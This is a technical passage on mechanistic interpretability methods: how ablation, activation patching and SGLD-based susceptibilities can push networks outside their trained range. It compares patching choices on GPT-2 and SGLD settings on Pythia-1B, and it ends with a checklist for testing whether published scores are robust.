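Both measures are used to draw conclusions about the trained network, but they are computed from altered copies of it. Ablation overwrites an activation, while SGLD shifts thousands of weights at once. A large enough change of either kind makes the network behave quite differently. The experimenter partly chooses the size of the change, so a score is more trustworthy if it stays about the same when that choice varies.

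### Activations the later layers never met

Training fits a layer's weights to the activations that earlier layers produce. The layer's response to other activations can be almost anything, because training never penalized that response.

Suppose a head always writes a value between 4 and 6 in one direction of the residual stream, and a later head has learned to subtract 5 from it. The later head then works with values between −1 and 1. Zero ablation of the first head leaves the later head with −5, and the loss may rise for that reason alone. If the first head's mean is 5, mean ablation leaves 0, which is within the usual range. But mean ablation can also introduce a value the head never writes. For example, a head that writes +1 inside brackets and −1 outside them has an average of 0 over a text with equal amounts of both.

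Activations taken from another prompt avoid both problems because the head did produce them, but they can be inconsistent with the network's other activations on the current prompt. For example, if two heads always write values of the same sign, patching in one head's output from a different prompt can give later layers +1 from one head and −1 from the other, a combination the unpatched network never produces.

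Ablating a head can give later heads inputs unlike those in training, and this matters more when many layers follow the ablated head. In the small transformer, head 1:2 is in the second layer and only the conversion to logits follows it, so this effect can't explain why susceptibility and ablation disagree for that head.

In deeper networks, the problem also affects the evidence for self-repair. Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 suggestion by Rushing and Nanda that "repair" may be the wrong description, because ablation always tests a network outside its normal range. What looks like other components compensating for the ablated one could partly be a reaction to unusual input.

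Susceptibilities have the same problem, because each SGLD draw in effect adds a vector to the head's output, and the head may never have produced anything like the result during training. If the vector is small, the later layers will probably process the result normally, so it matters how far SGLD moves the weights from their trained values.

### Noise against token replacement

By 2023, researchers had two common ways of making the corrupted prompt for activation patching, and Zhang and Nanda tested whether the choice mattered. Gaussian noising adds random numbers to the key tokens' embeddings, the vectors the network starts from. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. Symmetric token replacement swaps the key tokens for related ones of the same length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In both cases, Zhang and Nanda restored clean activations and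 measured how much of the prediction came back.

In one test on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, researchers restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, consistent with the 2022 claim by Meng and colleagues that the early-middle MLP layers are mainly responsible for recalling facts. With token replacement, the peak was hardly visible. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement, depending on how many layers they restored together.

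With noise, restoring three, five or ten layers together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each of those layers alone.

The other main test ran GPT-2 small on 500 sentences of the "John and Mary" kind. The researchers counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. With the probability of the right name as the metric, token replacement detected one of the three name movers and three of the four heads that guide them, while noise detected none of the name movers and two of the guiding heads. The two methods also disagreed under the other metrics.

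Zhang and Nanda then looked for signs that noise had disrupted the network. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Token replacement preserved this pattern, with the two names exchanging roles. Noise split the attention between the names, with 0.26 going to one and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that guide the name movers fully recovered the logit difference after token replacement (1.04), but only partly after noise (0.49). Noise also made a first-layer head look harmful, although earlier work had found that it helps with the task.

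The researchers called this evidence tentative and recommended token replacement wherever a suitable replacement exists. They didn't dismiss the results from noise as illusory. On some arithmetic problems in the 6-billion-weight GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peak. The attention measurements are the most convincing evidence because they show that the later heads behave abnormally, not only that the two methods disagree.

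Even with familiar activations, the results still depend on the experimenter's choices. The researchers had corrupted the second mention of the repeated name. When they instead corrupted the first mention and the other name, nearly all the variants found all three name movers, most of which they had missed before. This happened with both random replacement names and noise, so the result probably depends on which information the patch traces.

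*Every Ablation Is a Dose* found that the replacement value in an ablation can be ordinary for one pair of prompts and extreme for another. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues also tried replacing outputs with their mean at each position. Mean replacement had a rank correlation with the learning-coefficient estimate of 0.64 on bracket strings and 0.14 on ordinary text, compared with 0.64 and 0.16 for zero ablation.

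The choice between zero and mean ablation therefore made little difference to that comparison. The two ablations may still rank the components differently, because two rankings that each have a correlation of 0.64 with a third can have a correlation as low as −0.18 with each other.

### What γ, nβ and the step size do

For susceptibilities, γ and nβ define the localized posterior, and the step size determines how well SGLD samples from it. Without the loss term, each weight would have a standard deviation of 1/√γ around its trained value, which is 0.058 at γ = 300. Raising nβ narrows the distribution further in directions where the loss rises.

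At the small transformer's step size of 0.001, the pull towards the trained weights removes about 90% of any displacement within 14 steps, so the chain's starting point soon has little effect on its position. The finite step size also distorts the distribution slightly, so without the loss its standard deviation would settle at 0.060.

Larger steps cause more distortion, and the chain diverges when the step size times (nβ·μ + γ) exceeds 4, where μ is the curvature of the loss in some direction. With the original settings, it diverges when the curvature exceeds about 123. Smaller steps reduce these problems but slow the chain down. At a step size of 0.00001 and γ = 300, plain SGLD would need about 1,500 steps to shrink a displacement by 90%. In a much shorter run, the distance the chain travels depends mainly on the length of the run.

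### Standard settings in a model with a billion weights

Ji and colleagues measured how far SGLD moves the weights of Pythia-1B. They tested three heads in the first and middle layers, one later head, one MLP and the whole model, each at four checkpoints with two chains, for a total of 48 chains per setting. The first four rows of the table use the standard settings of a library for estimating learning coefficients. The fifth uses the settings from the researchers' sweep of all the components, and the last uses a very strong pull toward the trained weights. Displacement is given relative to the size of a typical weight in each matrix.

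| γ | nβ | Step size | Median displacement | Median KL from trained predictions | Chains that preserved predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 636 | 0.00001 | 2.96 | 1.56 | 0 of 48 |
| 100 | 636 | 0.0001 | 6.88 | 3.20 | 0 of 48 |
| 100 | 1,700 | 0.00001 | 2.96 | 2.24 | 0 of 48 |
| 100 | 1,700 | 0.0001 | 6.88 | 3.53 | 0 of 48 |
| 0.012 to 0.1 | 1.77 | 0.000005 to 0.000025 | 4.76 | 3.28 | 0 of 48 |
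| 1,000,000 | | 0.0000001 | 0.08 | 0.00016 | 48 of 48 |

Under the standard settings, almost all of the displacement comes from the noise, which is why changing nβ had no effect on it. At each step, the push from the loss was roughly a thousandth the size of the noise. Over 160 steps of size 0.00001, the noise alone would spread each weight by about 0.04, and the pull at γ = 100 reduces that spread by about 4 per cent.

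That small push still had a consistent direction, which in effect trained the model further on the bracket strings. The average loss along the chains often fell below the trained network's loss. The estimated learning coefficient was therefore negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 cases, although a true learning coefficient can't be negative.

Strengthening the pull didn't solve the problem. Keeping the weights within about 0.05 of their typical size requires γ of about 700,000. At that strength, the loss has almost no influence, and the chain samples only the prior, the bell curve that γ defines around the trained weights. The KL in the last row of the table is 0.00016 nats, so even nβ = 636 makes a weight setting only about 10 per cent less probable.

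Ji and colleagues therefore limited the draws directly. They displaced each component's weights in random directions and checked the network at the full displacement, half of it and a quarter of it. The KL could be at most 0.02 nats, which is roughly the KL between a 50–50 prediction and a 60–40 one. The loss could change by at most 0.1 nats and accuracy by at most 0.02, and no weight matrix could move by more than half its typical size.

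All 256 draws stayed within these limits for 99.96 per cent of the combinations of component and checkpoint at a displacement of 0.025, 88.5 per cent at 0.1 and 52 per cent at 0.2.

To include the influence of the loss, the researchers weighted each draw by exp(−τK), where K is the KL and τ has the role of nβ. This works only while the weights are fairly equal, and the weighted draws then still resemble the prior. At larger τ, a few draws have nearly all the weight, so they calculated the quadratic part of those estimates from the curvature instead. When they sampled directly at large τ with a more careful method, many chains failed the convergence checks. The limits keep the measurement close to the trained network, but they don't allow sampling of a large model where the data dominate.

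The limits are also conventions, since the theory does not favour 0.02 nats over 0.05. A measurement outside them may still contain information. The sweep in the fifth row tracked the growth of the model's ability to represent the distance to the last open bracket, with a partial correlation of 0.46, and no measurement within the limits did. For the whole model, however, the sweep's estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the trained model's loss across checkpoints. The displaced model predicts so poorly that its loss is similar at many checkpoints, so subtracting the trained model's loss from it gives little more than the trained model's loss with its sign reversed.

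### Whether the small transformer has the same problem

Ji and colleagues estimated learning coefficients, not susceptibilities, and their chains behave differently from those in the small transformer. In the small transformer, the pull toward the trained weights is strong relative to the step size, so the chains settle quickly, but a settled chain can still be far from those weights. The Pythia-1B figures imply a typical weight of roughly 0.014. If the small transformer's weights were that size, a standard deviation of 0.06 would be more than four times the typical weight. If its typical weight were 0.1, the standard deviation would be a little over half of that.

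Dividing a published learning coefficient by nβ gives the average extra loss of the draws, which is a rough check on how far sampling moves the network from its trained state. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 3 for a head means that the draws' loss is on average 0.1 nats higher than the trained network's, which is the largest change in loss that Ji and colleagues allowed. An estimate of 15 would mean an average increase of 0.5 nats.

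Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the SGLD settings on susceptibilities "remains poorly understood". Their checks varied the sampled tokens, the training seed and the form of the analysis, but not γ, nβ or the step size. The batch size and the number of draws differed between the whole-data-set and per-token analyses. Both analyses separated induction heads from multigram heads, which is some evidence that the separation doesn't depend closely on those two settings.

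### What should survive a change of settings

The magnitude of a susceptibility should depend on how far sampling moves the network from its trained state. When the pull toward the trained weights is stronger than the influence of the data, doubling the typical displacement makes a learning-coefficient estimate about 4 times as large and a susceptibility about 16 times as large. Baker and colleagues add that magnitudes also aren't comparable across changes in the data, because some new data sets are much further from the training data than others.

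Rankings of components are more robust than the sizes of the estimates. When Ji and colleagues halved and doubled the displacement and τ for 18 components, the rank correlations with the original order were between 0.975 and 1. In their earlier sweep, averaging only the last 60 steps of each chain instead of all 160 made the estimates about 1.9 times as large, but the rank correlation was 0.994. The loss was still rising in 90.5 per cent of those chains, so a stable ranking doesn't show that a chain has converged. It could reflect something simple, such as the sizes of the components' weights.

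These results concern learning coefficients, and the sign of a per-token susceptibility may be more fragile. In the quadratic model from earlier, each direction contributes −½·μ·(h − μ)/(nβ·μ + γ)², where μ is the average curvature and h is the token's. Suppose a head has two directions with average curvatures of 1 and 100, and a token has curvatures of 3 and 99 in them. At nβ = 30, the token's susceptibility is:

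| γ | Flat direction | Steep direction | Susceptibility (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −278 | +5 | −272 |
| 300 | −9.2 | +4.6 | −4.6 |
| 3,000 | −0.1 | +1.4 | +1.3 |

The head seems to express the token at γ = 300 and suppress it at γ = 3,000, although neither the network nor the text has changed. Standardizing the columns can't correct this reversal, because the settings change the balance between directions as well as the overall scale.

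The order of the tokens stops changing once γ is strong enough to outweigh the data in every direction. Beyond that point, all the scores shrink in proportion to 1/γ². Draws from the prior alone would therefore still give usable information about curvature, as long as sampling error is small compared with the scores. But nβ would no longer affect the scores, so researchers would be measuring the curvature at the trained weights and would learn nothing from the shape of the posterior.

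The groups of heads should change least, because they depend on agreement over many thousands of tokens and a few changes of sign matter little. This would be easy to test in the small transformer by halving and doubling γ and nβ, one at a time, and repeating the principal component analysis. At the published figure of about 200 processor-hours per network, the four additional runs would take about 800.

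For ablation, switching between reasonable replacement values should not change the sign of a large effect or which heads rank highest. It may change the size of the effect, as it did in the three ablations of head 1:6. A reversed sign, as with the first-layer head under noise, suggests that at least one of the interventions has disrupted the network.

### Checks to ask of a published score

Most of these checks need only a few more runs or a number that the researchers already have.

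| Measure | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | Report how far the draws move the weights and predictions | Weights move by several times their typical size, or the KL is far above 0.02 nats |
| Susceptibility | Plot the loss along each chain | The loss is still drifting at the end, or its average is below that of the trained network |
| Susceptibility | Halve and double γ and nβ | Tokens change sign or order, or heads change groups |
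| Susceptibility | Repeat the chains without the loss gradient | The scores barely change, so the data had little influence on the draws |
| Ablation | Compare zero, mean and resampled values | The effect changes sign, or a leading head drops out |
| Ablation | Turn the component down in steps, such as 5, 50 and 100 per cent | The effect reverses or jumps partway |
| Patching | Compare the attention of later heads before and after the intervention | Later heads attend in ways they don't on ordinary prompts |
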